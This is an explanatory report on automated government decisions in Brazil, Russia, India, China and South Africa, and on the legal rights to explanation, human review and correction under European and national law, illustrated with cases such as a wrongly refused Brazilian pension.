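# Oversight of automated government decisions in Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa

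## Automated administrative decisions and the ways to correct them

In February 2025 Josélia de Brito, a former sugarcane worker in northeastern Brazil, applied for her retirement pension through the government's app and was instantly refused because the system listed her as a man. According to Rest of World's *Brazil’s AI-powered social security app is wrongly rejecting claims* (2025), she got the pension a month later only because a contact at a farm workers' confederation took her case to the directors of the National Social Security Institute (INSS), which decides pensions and disability benefits.

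Her refusal was an automated administrative decision, which is a public body's decision about a person's rights or duties that software makes, or settles in practice, without an official weighing the case. Governments in Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa use software in this way to refuse benefits, cancel ration cards, block identity numbers, issue fines and ban travel. Most of these decisions are probably right. When one is wrong, the person has to find out what the software did, contest the decision and get it corrected, usually without a contact at headquarters.

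### Where the boundary lies

Few legal systems define an automated administrative decision. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions*, compared eleven systems, mostly European, and found one clear exception, Spain. A 2015 Spanish law covers any act that a public body performs entirely by electronic means, with no civil servant directly involved. The INSS leaflet *Reconhecimento automático* similarly describes the agency's automatic analysis as a check based on the form, the law and the government's databases, with no staff member taking part. China's data-protection statute defines automated decision-making in general, but no national law in China defines an automated administrative decision. The Peking University law professor Wang (2026), in *China*, points out that it is still an academic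 term.

The Spanish and Brazilian wordings both depend on whether an official took part, which is a poor test. For example, a benefits officer with two hundred files to clear by evening might open each one to find "refuse" already filled in, and click "confirm". The officer took part, but nobody weighed the case, so the software decided it in practice and the decision counts as automated.

Traffic fines are harder to classify as automated or human decisions. A camera photographs a car, software reads the number plate, finds the owner and drafts the fine, and a police officer signs it. The officer is making a decision if they look at each photograph and reject those with an unreadable plate, but not if they sign the fines in batches. The signature looks the same in both cases, so it is weak evidence that anyone thought about the case, though it is useful for showing who is responsible. According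 to Ferrari Zumbini, Austrian law normally requires a signature on every written decision, and the country's Constitutional Court accepts automated decisions without one only where a specific law makes the competent authority answerable for them.

Sometimes an automated decision takes effect without any official having decided the case. For example, if a clerk at the civil registry marks the wrong man as dead, the pension agency's software may read that record overnight and stop his pension, though nobody at either office decided to stop it. This is still an automated decision, because a payment stopped on the basis of a record that nobody checked. Such decisions are often the hardest to contest, since the registry can truthfully say that the agency stopped the payment, and the agency can truthfully say that the registry made the error.

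### Three kinds of system

A rule engine is software that applies written eligibility rules to the data in an application, then grants or refuses the application. Brazilian law lets women who have worked on the land retire at 55 and men at 60. De Brito was 55, so the wrong sex in her record probably explains her refusal, even though the rule was correct. An INSS spokesperson told Rest of World that automation "follows clear rules and regulations". There is no reason to doubt this, but the data the rules are applied to can be wrong or incomplete. IHU (2022), the website of a Brazilian Jesuit university institute, warned that the INSS "robot" uses only the national register of contributions and the limited fields of the form. It can therefore miss years of farm work, teaching or hazardous work, which a claimant has to prove with documents. The press calls the INSS app artificial intelligence,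 and it does use image and language processing to read the papers that people upload. *Balancing efficiency and public interest* (Nicolás and Sampaio, 2024) describes the core of the system as the application of social security regulations to requests.

Data matching means comparing a person's record with other databases and acting on any match or mismatch. In 2015, India's election commission began a programme to clean the voter rolls by comparing them with records from Aadhaar, the identity system that links a twelve-digit number to a person's fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. If one Aadhaar record seemed to fit two entries on the roll, the software treated them as duplicates. Two women in the same village with the same name and year of birth could be mistaken for one voter. *Automated Administration* (2022), a chapter on Indian administrative law, cites a press report that 3 million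 people in the state of Telangana were removed from the roll without the legally required procedure. A petition to the state's High Court put the figure at almost 2.7 million.

A statistical model, by contrast, scores or flags new cases using patterns found in past ones, rather than rules that someone has written. India's public health insurance for poor households uses one to search documents, images and clinical notes for suspicious claims. A flag can lead to an investigation, after which the claim can be rejected. The government has not published the basis for these flags.

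The difference matters to anyone contesting the result. If a rule engine was used, they can ask which rule and which entry led to the refusal. With data matching, they can ask which record in which database led to it. If the refusal was based on a model's score, even the agency that uses the model may be unable to give that kind of explanation.

Most documented failures come from rule engines and data matching, which are old and fairly simple techniques. They go wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a misspelt name or an outdated register. Failures of secret models may be underreported, since a person flagged by one may never find out, while a refused claimant at least knows about the refusal. This may explain part of the difference, but most of the people harmed are still not dealing with an inscrutable AI.

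### Two kinds of error

Wrongful exclusion means refusing or removing someone who meets the legal conditions for a benefit, and wrongful inclusion means granting the benefit to someone who does not. Stricter checks against one usually increase the other.

Suppose an agency compares 1,000 grant applicants with a payroll register to find the 100 who are hiding a job, and the register is full of spelling mistakes. If the software requires an exact match of name and date of birth, it might miss 40 of the 100 (wrongful inclusions) and flag 5 of the 900 honest applicants (wrongful exclusions). If it also accepts similar names, wrongful inclusions might fall to 10, but wrongful exclusions might rise to 70 because some honest applicants have names like those on the payroll. Honest applicants outnumber the others nine to one, so even a low rate of false matches harms many of them. Changing how close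 a match must be reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Reducing both requires better data or an official who checks the doubtful matches.

Agencies feel more pressure to avoid wrongful payments than wrongful refusals. A payment to the wrong person shows up in the accounts, and someone eventually has to explain it. A wrongful refusal saves money and goes unnoticed until the person complains, which is hard for someone like de Brito, who cannot read and had her daughter file the claims. Brazil's federal comptroller, CGU, linked a rise in the share of refusals to the introduction of automatic analysis at INSS, and saw a high risk of wrong decisions in the new rules for refusing claims. The rise shows that the check became stricter, but it does not prove that people were wrongly excluded, since officials may have been too lenient before.

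### The routes of correction

The easiest remedy is to correct the data. Data-protection laws in all five countries give people some right to do this, and INSS, Brazil's social security agency, lets people correct their information in its app. The office that keeps a record can change it, but generally cannot reverse another office's decision based on that record or pay the benefits the person missed, so the person often has to apply again. INSS accepts a new application 30 days after a refusal, according to the regional news site Anota Manaus.

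The next step is an internal appeal, which the administration itself hears. An appeal board can usually consider new documents and replace the decision with its own, but it cannot set aside the statute or regulation that the software applies. How useful the appeal is depends on whether it includes human review, meaning a fresh look by an official who has the power and the information to change the result. A reviewer who sees only the screen that produced the refusal will refuse again. According to the INSS leaflet, a file may go to a staff member "if necessary", which does not give people a right to have one look at it. People who appeal against INSS do so through the same app and wait 278 days on average, by the institute's own figures. Even a successful claim can need correcting. An internal audit of INSS on gov.br, the federal government's portal, found that automatic grants did not assure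 people a chance to add documents or have the analysis continued.

Courts can go further through judicial review, in which they examine whether an administrative decision or rule is lawful. Judges can annul the decision and send it back, and in many systems they can also strike down the rule behind it, which helps everyone in the same position. Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Comparative Studies*, describes an Italian case in which software posted highly ranked teachers to schools far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got their first choice. Italy's highest administrative court annulled the postings because the ministry had not published the criteria and no official had meaningfully supervised the process, though it did not object to algorithms as such. In India, taxpayers went to the High Courts in Bombay and Delhi after a new automated scheme led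 to tax assessments without a hearing.

Going to court is slow and costs money. Courts rarely redesign a system, and a judge who finds a decision unlawful will often return the case to the agency that made it. De Bellis (2026) found in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* that legal systems differ on whether an association can sue for a whole group. This matters a great deal when each person has lost only a small sum.

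An audit institution is a public body that checks how other public bodies work and spend. Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts (TCU) is one, and a court in name only. It cannot award anyone a pension, but it can examine a system that claimants never see and measure how often it goes wrong. As Correio da Manhã (2025) reported, the TCU found faults in 10.94% of the automatic refusals it examined at INSS and in 13.20% of the manual ones, and judged both rates too high. The higher manual rate is a reason to doubt that going back to manual decisions would reduce faults. The TCU ordered INSS to fit staff targets to the difficulty of the work, tell its staff about the faults and give them clearer technical support. Such orders help future claimants rather than those already refused. Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026) reports that a later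 TCU audit of the automatic system found that the goal of shorter queues had been only partly achieved.

A data-protection authority oversees how personal data is handled and, depending on the state, can order a public body to correct a record or stop using it. It does not decide whether the person qualifies for the grant. Its independence from the government also varies by state. In China, when a state organ breaks the data-protection law, the order to correct the violation may come from the organ's own superior body.

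Ombudsmen investigate complaints free of charge, but in most countries they can only make recommendations. South Africa's Public Protector is an exception, because the Constitutional Court held in 2016 that the government must comply with the Protector's remedial action unless a court sets it aside. In Brazil, Russia and China, prosecutors can challenge unlawful administrative acts as well as prosecute crimes, but nobody can make them take a case. Brazil's federal prosecution service sent INSS a recommendation about foreign residents whose biometrics INSS's systems could not validate (MPF, 2026). A complaint in the document attributes this to a missing connection to the police database that holds the biometrics. The recommendation is not binding, but the prosecutors can sue if INSS ignores it.

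### The five states and their courts

Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa were the only members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, until it admitted others in 2024. All five run automated administration on a very large scale. In Brazil, Dataprev, the state company that built the INSS app, processes data for 34.4 million social security beneficiaries, according to *Labour and Employment Products Solutions and numbers* (Assumpcao, 2025). INSS refused an average of 668,600 claims a month from January to May 2026, including both automated and manual decisions, according to *Fila do INSS cai para 1,55 milhão em julho* (O Popular, 2026). The five countries have different legal systems, so similar software comes before very different judges. Brazil and Russia work from codes in the continental European tradition, India and South Africa took much of their administrative law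 from England, and China's courts answer to a ruling party.

In Brazil, claims against INSS go mainly to the federal courts, which have a small-claims branch where people can sue without a lawyer. Judges there grant benefits themselves rather than only sending cases back, and Anota Manaus cites INSS data showing that 90% of special pensions for hazardous work come through the courts. World Justice Project (2025), a US organisation that ranks countries on the rule of law, put Brazil 74th of 143 for limits on government power and 77th for civil justice. Despite these middling ranks, judges' readiness to rule against INSS suggests that a lack of judicial independence is not the main obstacle in pension cases.

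Russians challenge most official decisions in the ordinary courts, under a procedural code in force since 2015, while businesses go to separate commercial courts. The president appoints most federal judges and, since 2020, can ask the upper house of parliament to dismiss senior ones. Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives Russia 12 points out of 100. In the 2025 rule-of-law index, Russia fell 4.9%, the most of any state, according to Pulse-Z's *How the Rule of Law is Measured*. Both measure the whole political order, so they are a better guide to a case that matters to the Kremlin than to a dispute over a parking fine. Russians have also lost the outside check of the European Court of Human Rights, which cannot hear complaints about anything that happened after 16 September 2022.

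India has no separate French-style administrative courts. Anyone can petition a state's High Court for an order against a public body, or the Supreme Court if the case involves fundamental rights. Judges strongly defend their independence, and in 2015 the Supreme Court struck down a constitutional amendment that would have given the government a say in choosing them. Delay is a bigger problem. The exam-preparation site Adda247 reports that India ranked 86th in the 2025 index and lists judicial delays among the reasons for its decline.

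China came 92nd in the same index, only six places lower, but the overall rank also rewards public order, so it is a poor measure of the courts. Chinese citizens can ask a higher authority to reconsider a decision or sue in the people's courts, which can annul an individual decision but not a regulation. Freedom House says the one-party system does not tolerate impartial courts. Wang writes that no citizen has yet sued the government over an automated administrative decision, which can only be true if the term excludes camera fines, since drivers do challenge those in court. The best-known case of accountability that Wang cites never reached a judge. In 2022 officials in Henan province turned the health codes of would-be protesters red to keep them from travelling, and a few low-ranking officials lost their posts after an outcry online.

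South Africans have a constitutional right to administrative action that is lawful, reasonable and procedurally fair, and to written reasons when it harms them. The High Court enforces this right under a statute of 2000, and the Constitutional Court is the highest court. Section 165 of the Constitution makes the courts independent, and they have used that independence. In 2021 the Constitutional Court sent a former president, Jacob Zuma, to prison for defying its order. Few people who lose a small monthly payment can afford to litigate at that level, so organisations usually bring these cases, as happened with the Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant for working-age adults with almost no income.

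## What European law entitles a person to know

The best-known rights to learn how software reached a decision are European. Most come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied to companies and public bodies across the European Union since May 2018. Lawmakers in Brazil and China drew on it for their own data-protection laws. The GDPR sets a demanding standard but has some large gaps.

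### Four articles of the GDPR

The GDPR places its duties on the "controller", the company or public body that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. Under Article 13, a controller that collects data from a person must tell them if it will use the data for automated decision-making, and give "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences. Article 14 extends these duties to data from other sources, such as a payroll register, but not where a law expressly provides for the data sharing, which is common between public bodies.

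These are general notices, which an agency can print on a form before it has decided anything. Article 15 entitles a person, on request, to find out whether a controller holds data about them, and to get a copy of that data and the same information about the logic. Because they can ask after a refusal, Article 15 is the most useful of the three to someone trying to understand a result.

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a pension clearly has such an effect. A simple rule engine counts as automated processing, as does a statistical model.

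Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Read literally, that would exclude any decision an official approved with one click. Most of the duty to explain the logic would no longer apply either, because Articles 13 to 15 tie that duty to Article 22. The EU's data-protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they adopted in 2018, under which human involvement counts only if the official has the authority and competence to change the decision. Under the guidelines, two hundred pre-filled refusals would still fall within Article 22 if an officer only clicked "confirm" on each. But the guidelines do not bind courts, and an applicant cannot see how long the officer spent on the file.

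The ban has three exceptions. A controller may automate a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards. Governments rely on the last exception. Ferrari Zumbini's *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process* gives the example of Germany, which since 2017 has allowed fully automated administrative decisions only where the authority has no discretion. An authority could therefore automate a decision on a pension that depends on age and years of contributions, but not on a kiosk licence that depends on the needs of the neighbourhood.

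Article 22 also sets minimum safeguards: human intervention, a chance to express one's point of view, and a right to contest the decision. These apply only to decisions based on contract or consent. When a law authorises the decision, the legislature sets the safeguards. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose reading of EU law binds national courts, held that such a law must include at least the same three rights, as well as measures to reduce errors and correct inaccurate data. Article 23 still lets legislatures restrict these rights for purposes such as taxation and social security, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate.

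### When a score is the decision

The CJEU's 2023 ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* is usually known as SCHUFA, after a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay a loan. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its clients made the actual decisions. Hesse's data-protection commissioner declined to intervene, so OQ went to court.

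The German judges asked the CJEU whether a score can itself be an automated decision when somebody else acts on it. The CJEU held that it can, if the other party "draws strongly" on the score. In this case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The Court was concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a controller can breach it even if the person never invokes it.

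Public bodies often split the work in the same way. If a tax office calculates a fraud score and a housing agency stops payments to nearly everyone above a threshold, the score is probably the decision, and the tax office has to explain it. The law is less clear when the software and the officer belong to the same agency. The CJEU reasoned from the risk of evasion where three parties are involved, and did not define how closely an officer must examine a recommendation before the decision stops being automated. An agency may therefore still be able to avoid the rules on automated decisions through token human involvement.

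### What an explanation must contain

In the second case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. The data-protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it claimed trade secrecy for the rest. In October 2019 a federal court found this insufficient. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that judgment, then decided that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing new.

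CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert. The expert concluded that the agency should disclose the data it had used, the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also concluded that the agency should list the scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its account. She had good reason to check, because the information she had received suggested very good credit, whereas the agency had actually assessed her as unable to afford €10 a month.

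The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this Article 15 required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU answered that CK had "a genuine right to an explanation" of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Lawyers had argued for years over whether the GDPR contained such a right, since the word "explanation" appears only in its preamble. The Court said that a controller cannot meet the duty by handing over a complex formula or describing every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough, and that the complexity of the system does not excuse the controller from explaining. It suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

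For a rule engine, the explanation can be very short. If the wrong sex in her record was the cause, Josélia de Brito needed to be told only this: "Our record lists you as a man. Men qualify at 60 and you are 55. As a woman, you would qualify." Her daughter could have read it to her from the phone. A model with three hundred inputs is harder to explain this way, because many different changes might reverse the result and the controller chooses which to mention.

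The Court treated checking the data as a separate matter, covered by the part of Article 15 that lets people see and copy their records. It also held that a controller that invokes a trade secret, or the privacy of other people in its files, must give the disputed material to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a business secret, and the Court held that EU law does not allow such a rule. Controllers can therefore no longer decide their own secrecy claims, though the person may still get a judge's assurance instead of the information.

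### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's 2024 AI Act contains another right to explanation. RGPD's *Article 86* reproduces the wording, which covers people affected by a decision that a "deployer" bases on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in the Act's Annex III. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*, a deployer is any organisation that uses the system, including a public authority. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. Annex III includes systems that authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits. Article 86 excludes the critical infrastructure systems that Annex III also lists.

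Article 86 mainly extends the right to an explanation to decisions that are not solely automated. An official who studies the file and then follows the AI's recommendation still owes an explanation. Article 86 adds little for fully automated decisions, because it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the right may have limited practical effect for this reason and because it covers only high-risk systems.

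Article 86 also covers only AI, and the Act's preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, Conticelli thinks it would be difficult to apply the Act to a hypothetical platform, based on a real Dutch case, that uses fixed criteria to refuse a restaurant owner a pandemic bonus. Rule engines and data matching cause most of the documented failures, so Article 86 would probably not cover many of the people who need it.

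The right in Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, although many of the Act's other rules were postponed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the AI Act and the GDPR. The AI part became law in July 2026. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but the omnibus postponed the classification rules and most duties for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The preamble to European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards and the slow creation of national oversight bodies as the reasons. European Commission's *Article 86* shows that the article is in the part on remedies, outside the postponed chapter. The omnibus did not amend it.

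The right to an explanation under Article 86 may not be usable yet, because an agency can argue that no system counts as high-risk until the classification rules apply. Under the amended text in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules start to apply generally come under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Those meant for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Courts will have to decide whether the agency's argument is right and whether the 2030 deadline also governs Article 86. If it does, someone refused a benefit by an existing system might have no right to an explanation under the Act until then.

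The GDPR part of the omnibus has moved more slowly than the AI part. The Commission's proposal would move Article 22 away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups that opposes the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that a draft compromise among national governments appears to drop this change. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) found that the two parts had diverged sharply after negotiators reached a provisional deal on the AI part in May. Article 22 had not changed by then.

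### A French rule for public bodies

France has had a rule specifically for public bodies since 2016. Ferrari Zumbini explains that they must tell people when they have based an individual decision on algorithmic processing, and must give them the system's rules on request. A 2017 decree lists what the answer must contain: how far and in what way the software contributed to the decision, which data it used and where they came from, the parameters and weights applied to that person, and the operations the software carried out. A refused applicant could learn from this which register supplied a wrong entry.

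The French rule goes further than either EU law in some respects. It applies even if an official took part in the decision, and it covers rule-based software as well as AI. According to Ferrari Zumbini, French courts do not let an authority plead trade secrecy when the algorithm affects individual rights. In 2018 France's Constitutional Council added that an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control.

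People in France can also request the source code. In September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court granted Civio, a non-profit, similar access to the code of Bosco, the program that determines who is eligible for a social welfare subsidy. Code is useless to most claimants, and the CJEU was right not to treat a formula as an explanation. But code can be more useful than an explanation to an organisation with programmers, since one faulty line may affect thousands of people who never complained.

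Authorities also have an ordinary duty to give reasons for a decision, meaning the facts and legal grounds behind it. The restaurant owner in Conticelli's example got no reasons and no hearing, and could not correct her form once the platform had refused it. Conticelli concludes that someone in the owner's position could probably have the refusal reviewed, whether or not software made it. With a rule engine, good reasons and a good explanation are almost the same thing. They differ when a model's score settles the case, because an authority can state the legal ground ("suspected fraud") without revealing what produced the score.

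### Is the right worth having?

An explanation does not by itself correct an error. For example, a pensioner who learns that the civil registry lists him as dead still has to get both the entry and the decision changed.

Enforcing the right can also take years. CK won her case in October 2019, but the CJEU did not tell the Vienna court what she could ask for until February 2025. Few people seem to try, and someone who does not know that software made the decision has no reason to ask how it works. Direct figures on how many try are scarce, but Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out that SCHUFA was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, five and a half years after the GDPR took effect.

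Agencies object that explanations help people cheat. If a fraud model flags claimants who share a bank account, telling them so teaches fraudsters to open separate ones. This is a serious argument for keeping some details of fraud detection secret, but a poor one for hiding eligibility rules, which the law already makes public.

The best reply to the sceptics is that an explanation gives people evidence for an appeal. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that people cannot challenge a wrong or unfair decision without knowing why a system made it. In CK's case, the CJEU said the right serves the same purpose. A reviewer has nothing to check if a person says only "I disagree", but could settle the appeal in minutes if the person says "your record lists me as a man, and here is my birth certificate". This reply is convincing for rule engines and data matching, because the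 error is often in a single entry and the explanation is easy to give. It is weaker where a person has no independent body to appeal to, or cannot live without the money until the appeal ends.

### Five questions for any automated decision

The European rules suggest five questions to ask about any system, in any country. The answer in the statute may differ from the answer people get in practice.

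1. Notice: does the authority tell the person, without being asked, that software made the decision or contributed to it?
2. Logic: can the person find out, in words they understand, which rule or criterion produced the result in their own case?
3. Personal data: can they see the records that the software used, and learn which office supplied them?
4. Human review: do they have a right to it, or does it depend on the authority's choice?
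5. Ability to contest: can they challenge the decision before a body that can overturn it, at a cost they can afford and soon enough to matter?

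## Obtaining reasons in the five states

Suppose a woman loses her job in March and applies in June for a monthly grant for unemployed people. Her former employer never reported her dismissal, so the national employment register still lists her as employed. Software checks her application against the register and refuses it the same day. She has a dismissal letter that would be enough to correct the error, but she does not know she needs to submit it.

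An applicant might be refused with only the words "income above the threshold". That is a reason, because it gives a fact and points to the rule that makes the fact matter. If she knows the fact is wrong but not where it came from, she cannot tell which document would disprove it. An explanation would add the database, the entry and the date: "On 31 May the employment register listed you as working for Santos Textiles, with no end date." She would then know which office holds the wrong entry and what to send.

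Ferrari Zumbini compared national systems and concluded that automation leaves guarantees such as the duty to give reasons in place but profoundly transforms them. One small example is the clerk's ability to explain a refusal. A clerk who refused a claim by hand usually knew more than the letter contained and could answer questions at the counter. When software picks the reason from a list, the clerk may see only the phrase that the applicant received and have nothing to add.

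A person seeking reasons for an automated government decision in the five states will usually need both administrative law and data-protection law. Administrative law contains the older duty to give reasons. Data-protection law gives people access to their records and, in some states, to the logic of the automated processing.

### Brazil's review without a human reviewer

Article 20 of Brazil's data-protection law, the LGPD, lets people request a review of decisions that affect their interests and rest solely on automated processing of personal data. On request, the controller must also give clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures it used, subject to trade secrets (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei nº 13.709, de 14 de agosto de 2018*, 2018). If the controller withholds this information as a trade secret, the national data-protection agency, ANPD, may audit the system, but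 only for discrimination.

Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law covers people when automated decisions "affect their interests", a lower bar than the GDPR's "legal effects", but it does not ban such decisions. Maranhão, of the University of São Paulo, argues that Brazil's rules differ from the European ones because its legislators created a right to review. An agency may therefore automate a refusal without asking anyone's permission, and the safeguard applies only once the person complains.

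The review need not involve a person. The original LGPD of 2018 required a human reviewer, a provisional measure removed the requirement that December, and Congress then put it back as a separate paragraph. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph in July 2019. His stated grounds, in Presidência da República's *Mensagem nº 288, de 8 de julho de 2019* (2019), were that human review of every automated decision would make many companies' business plans unviable, especially those of start-ups, and would harm the supply of credit, affecting inflation and monetary policy.

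The arguments in the veto message concern banks and start-ups, not pensions or grants. They are weak even for companies, because the vetoed paragraph required ANPD to consider an organisation's nature and size and the volume of its data processing. ANPD could have exempted start-ups and still required a human reviewer at INSS. CGU, the federal comptroller, was one of the bodies that asked for the veto, and it later warned of wrong automatic refusals at INSS.

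Congress upheld the veto in October 2019. Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company, concludes in *Congresso aprecia veto ao artigo 20 da LGPD* that another machine may now carry out the review. If that machine applies the same rule to the same register, the woman with the dismissal letter will get the same answer. The law does not forbid human review, however. Silva and Silva point out in *A visão dos tribunais sobre a revisão das decisões automatizadas* that it does not say who must do the reviewing, which leaves the question to ANPD and the courts.

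ANPD has been slow to clarify Article 20 of the LGPD. It called for contributions on AI and Article 20 in November 2024 and summarised them in a technical note in May 2025. Furtado's *Insights from the ANPD's new technical note on automated decisions* describes the note as a step towards regulation. According to Machado and Vieira's *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026* (2026), ANPD's technical staff were still drafting the AI guidance at the end of June 2026, almost eight years after the LGPD was passed. A separate draft regulation on people's data rights, including Article 20, was waiting for the board to decide whether to consult the public.

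The courts have moved a little faster, mostly in disputes with companies. In 2024 the Superior Court of Justice, Brazil's highest court for ordinary federal law, accepted that a driver removed from a ride-hailing app could seek review under Article 20.

Public bodies are not exempt from Article 20, although the LGPD does not cover public security or criminal investigation. However, ANPD cannot fine public bodies. If one breaks the law, under Article 31 ANPD "may" send it a notice with measures to end the violation. Controllers have 15 days under the LGPD to provide a full statement of where a person's data came from and which criteria they applied, but for public bodies the law refers to the deadlines in older statutes.

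### Brazil's AI bill

Bill PL 2338/2023 would restore a right to human review, at least for some systems. The Senate passed it on 10 December 2024 after almost 200 amendments, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). The bill sorts AI systems by their risk to people's lives and fundamental rights. For high-risk systems, which include those that decide access to essential public services, the Senate's text gives people the right to get an explanation, contest the result and have a human review it.

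The bill might still not help the woman in the example, because it defines AI as a system that infers its outputs from data, and a rule engine that looks up "employed: yes" and prints a refusal arguably infers nothing. The EU's AI Act has the same gap. The scope of the bill's right to human review also depends on the context, the risk and the state of the technology.

The bill has been in the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, since 17 March 2025, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research organisation, counted 12 public hearings in the Chamber's special committee between May and September of that year. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, said the text was still being prepared and needed prior agreement with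 the Senate. Any amendments by the Chamber would send the bill back to the Senate, so agreeing on the text first could save months.

A month later, the leaders postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). On 5 November, Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) still described the bill as being before the Chamber.

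According to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026), a Chamber committee approved another bill in June 2026, on the rights of AI consumers, including human review of automated decisions. Someone who claims a state grant is probably not a consumer, so this bill may do more for bank customers.

### Bans with wide exceptions in Russia and South Africa

Russia's personal-data law, Federal Law 152-FZ of 2006, looks stricter than Brazil's. Article 16 prohibits decisions based exclusively on automated processing if they have legal consequences for a person or otherwise affect their rights and legitimate interests. Such decisions are allowed if the person consents in writing, or if a federal law authorises them and provides measures to protect the person's rights. A benefits agency should be able to avoid the ban easily by including a consent clause in its application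 form.

Article 16 also obliges whoever processes the data to explain how it makes the decision and what the legal consequences may be, to let the person object, and to answer the objection within 30 days. Because this is a duty to explain the procedure, a statement such as "We compare your application with tax and employment data" would probably satisfy it, even though it would not tell the woman which entry was wrong. The article does not require a human to consider the objection.

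She would do better with Article 14 of the same law, which entitles her to see her data and learn their source. The agency has ten working days to reply and can take five more if it gives a reason. Other federal laws can restrict this access for purposes such as security, criminal investigation or the control of money laundering, but these restrictions should rarely apply to an employment record. Article 16 seems to appear in few published judgments, perhaps because the exceptions cover most of what the state does.

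South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) has a narrower ban. Section 71 covers decisions with legal or substantial effects that are based solely on automated processing "intended to provide a profile" of the person, such as their creditworthiness, reliability, health or conduct. A model that scores spending habits to judge whether someone is poor may well build a profile, but a program that only finds a person's name in an employment register probably does not. Section 71 may therefore miss the most common kind of refusal.

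The ban in section 71 of POPIA has an exception for decisions under a law or code of conduct that specifies appropriate protection. Another exception covers contracts, and it is the only one for which section 71 itself requires the organisation to reveal enough of the "underlying logic" for the person to respond. Someone applying for a phone contract therefore has a clearer right to the logic than someone applying for a grant. POPIA also excludes processing by public bodies for national security and crime prevention, to the extent that other legislation contains adequate safeguards. South African courts do not seem to have published a judgment that depends on section 71.

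### The right to refuse a machine's decision in China

On paper, China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, contains one of the strongest rights to an explanation among the five states. Article 24 requires automated decision-making to be transparent and its results fair. If a decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, they can demand an explanation and can refuse a decision made solely by automated means.

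Article 33 applies the PIPL to state organs, except where the law's section on them provides otherwise. Wang reasons that because this section contains nothing about automated decisions, Article 24 must bind agencies as it binds companies. This is a sound reading of the text, but no court has tested it in a case against an agency.

Article 24 also leaves unclear what refusing a decision achieves. Someone who refuses a company's automated loan offer can go to another lender. If the woman rejects an automated refusal, it would make sense for an official to decide her case afresh, but Article 24 does not say so and sets no deadline. State organs can also withhold notice and access when the law requires secrecy or when telling the person would impede their statutory duties, and a fraud team could interpret that second ground very broadly.

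Wang describes how Chinese agencies typically have private technology companies build their systems. This may create a practical obstacle too, since the office that owes the explanation may have to get it from a contractor. Wang considers implementation the biggest challenge, and writes that the mild punishment of the officials who misused Henan's health codes left the impression that the PIPL was "more or less powerless" against the state.

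### No such right in India

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 and the rules that the government issued in November 2025 give people no right to receive an explanation of an automated decision, refuse one or have a human review it. The closest provision requires personal data to be complete, accurate and consistent if they are likely to be used to make a decision about the person. The rules' standards for state benefits also require the agency to name a contact who can answer questions about the processing, but set no requirements for the content of the answer.

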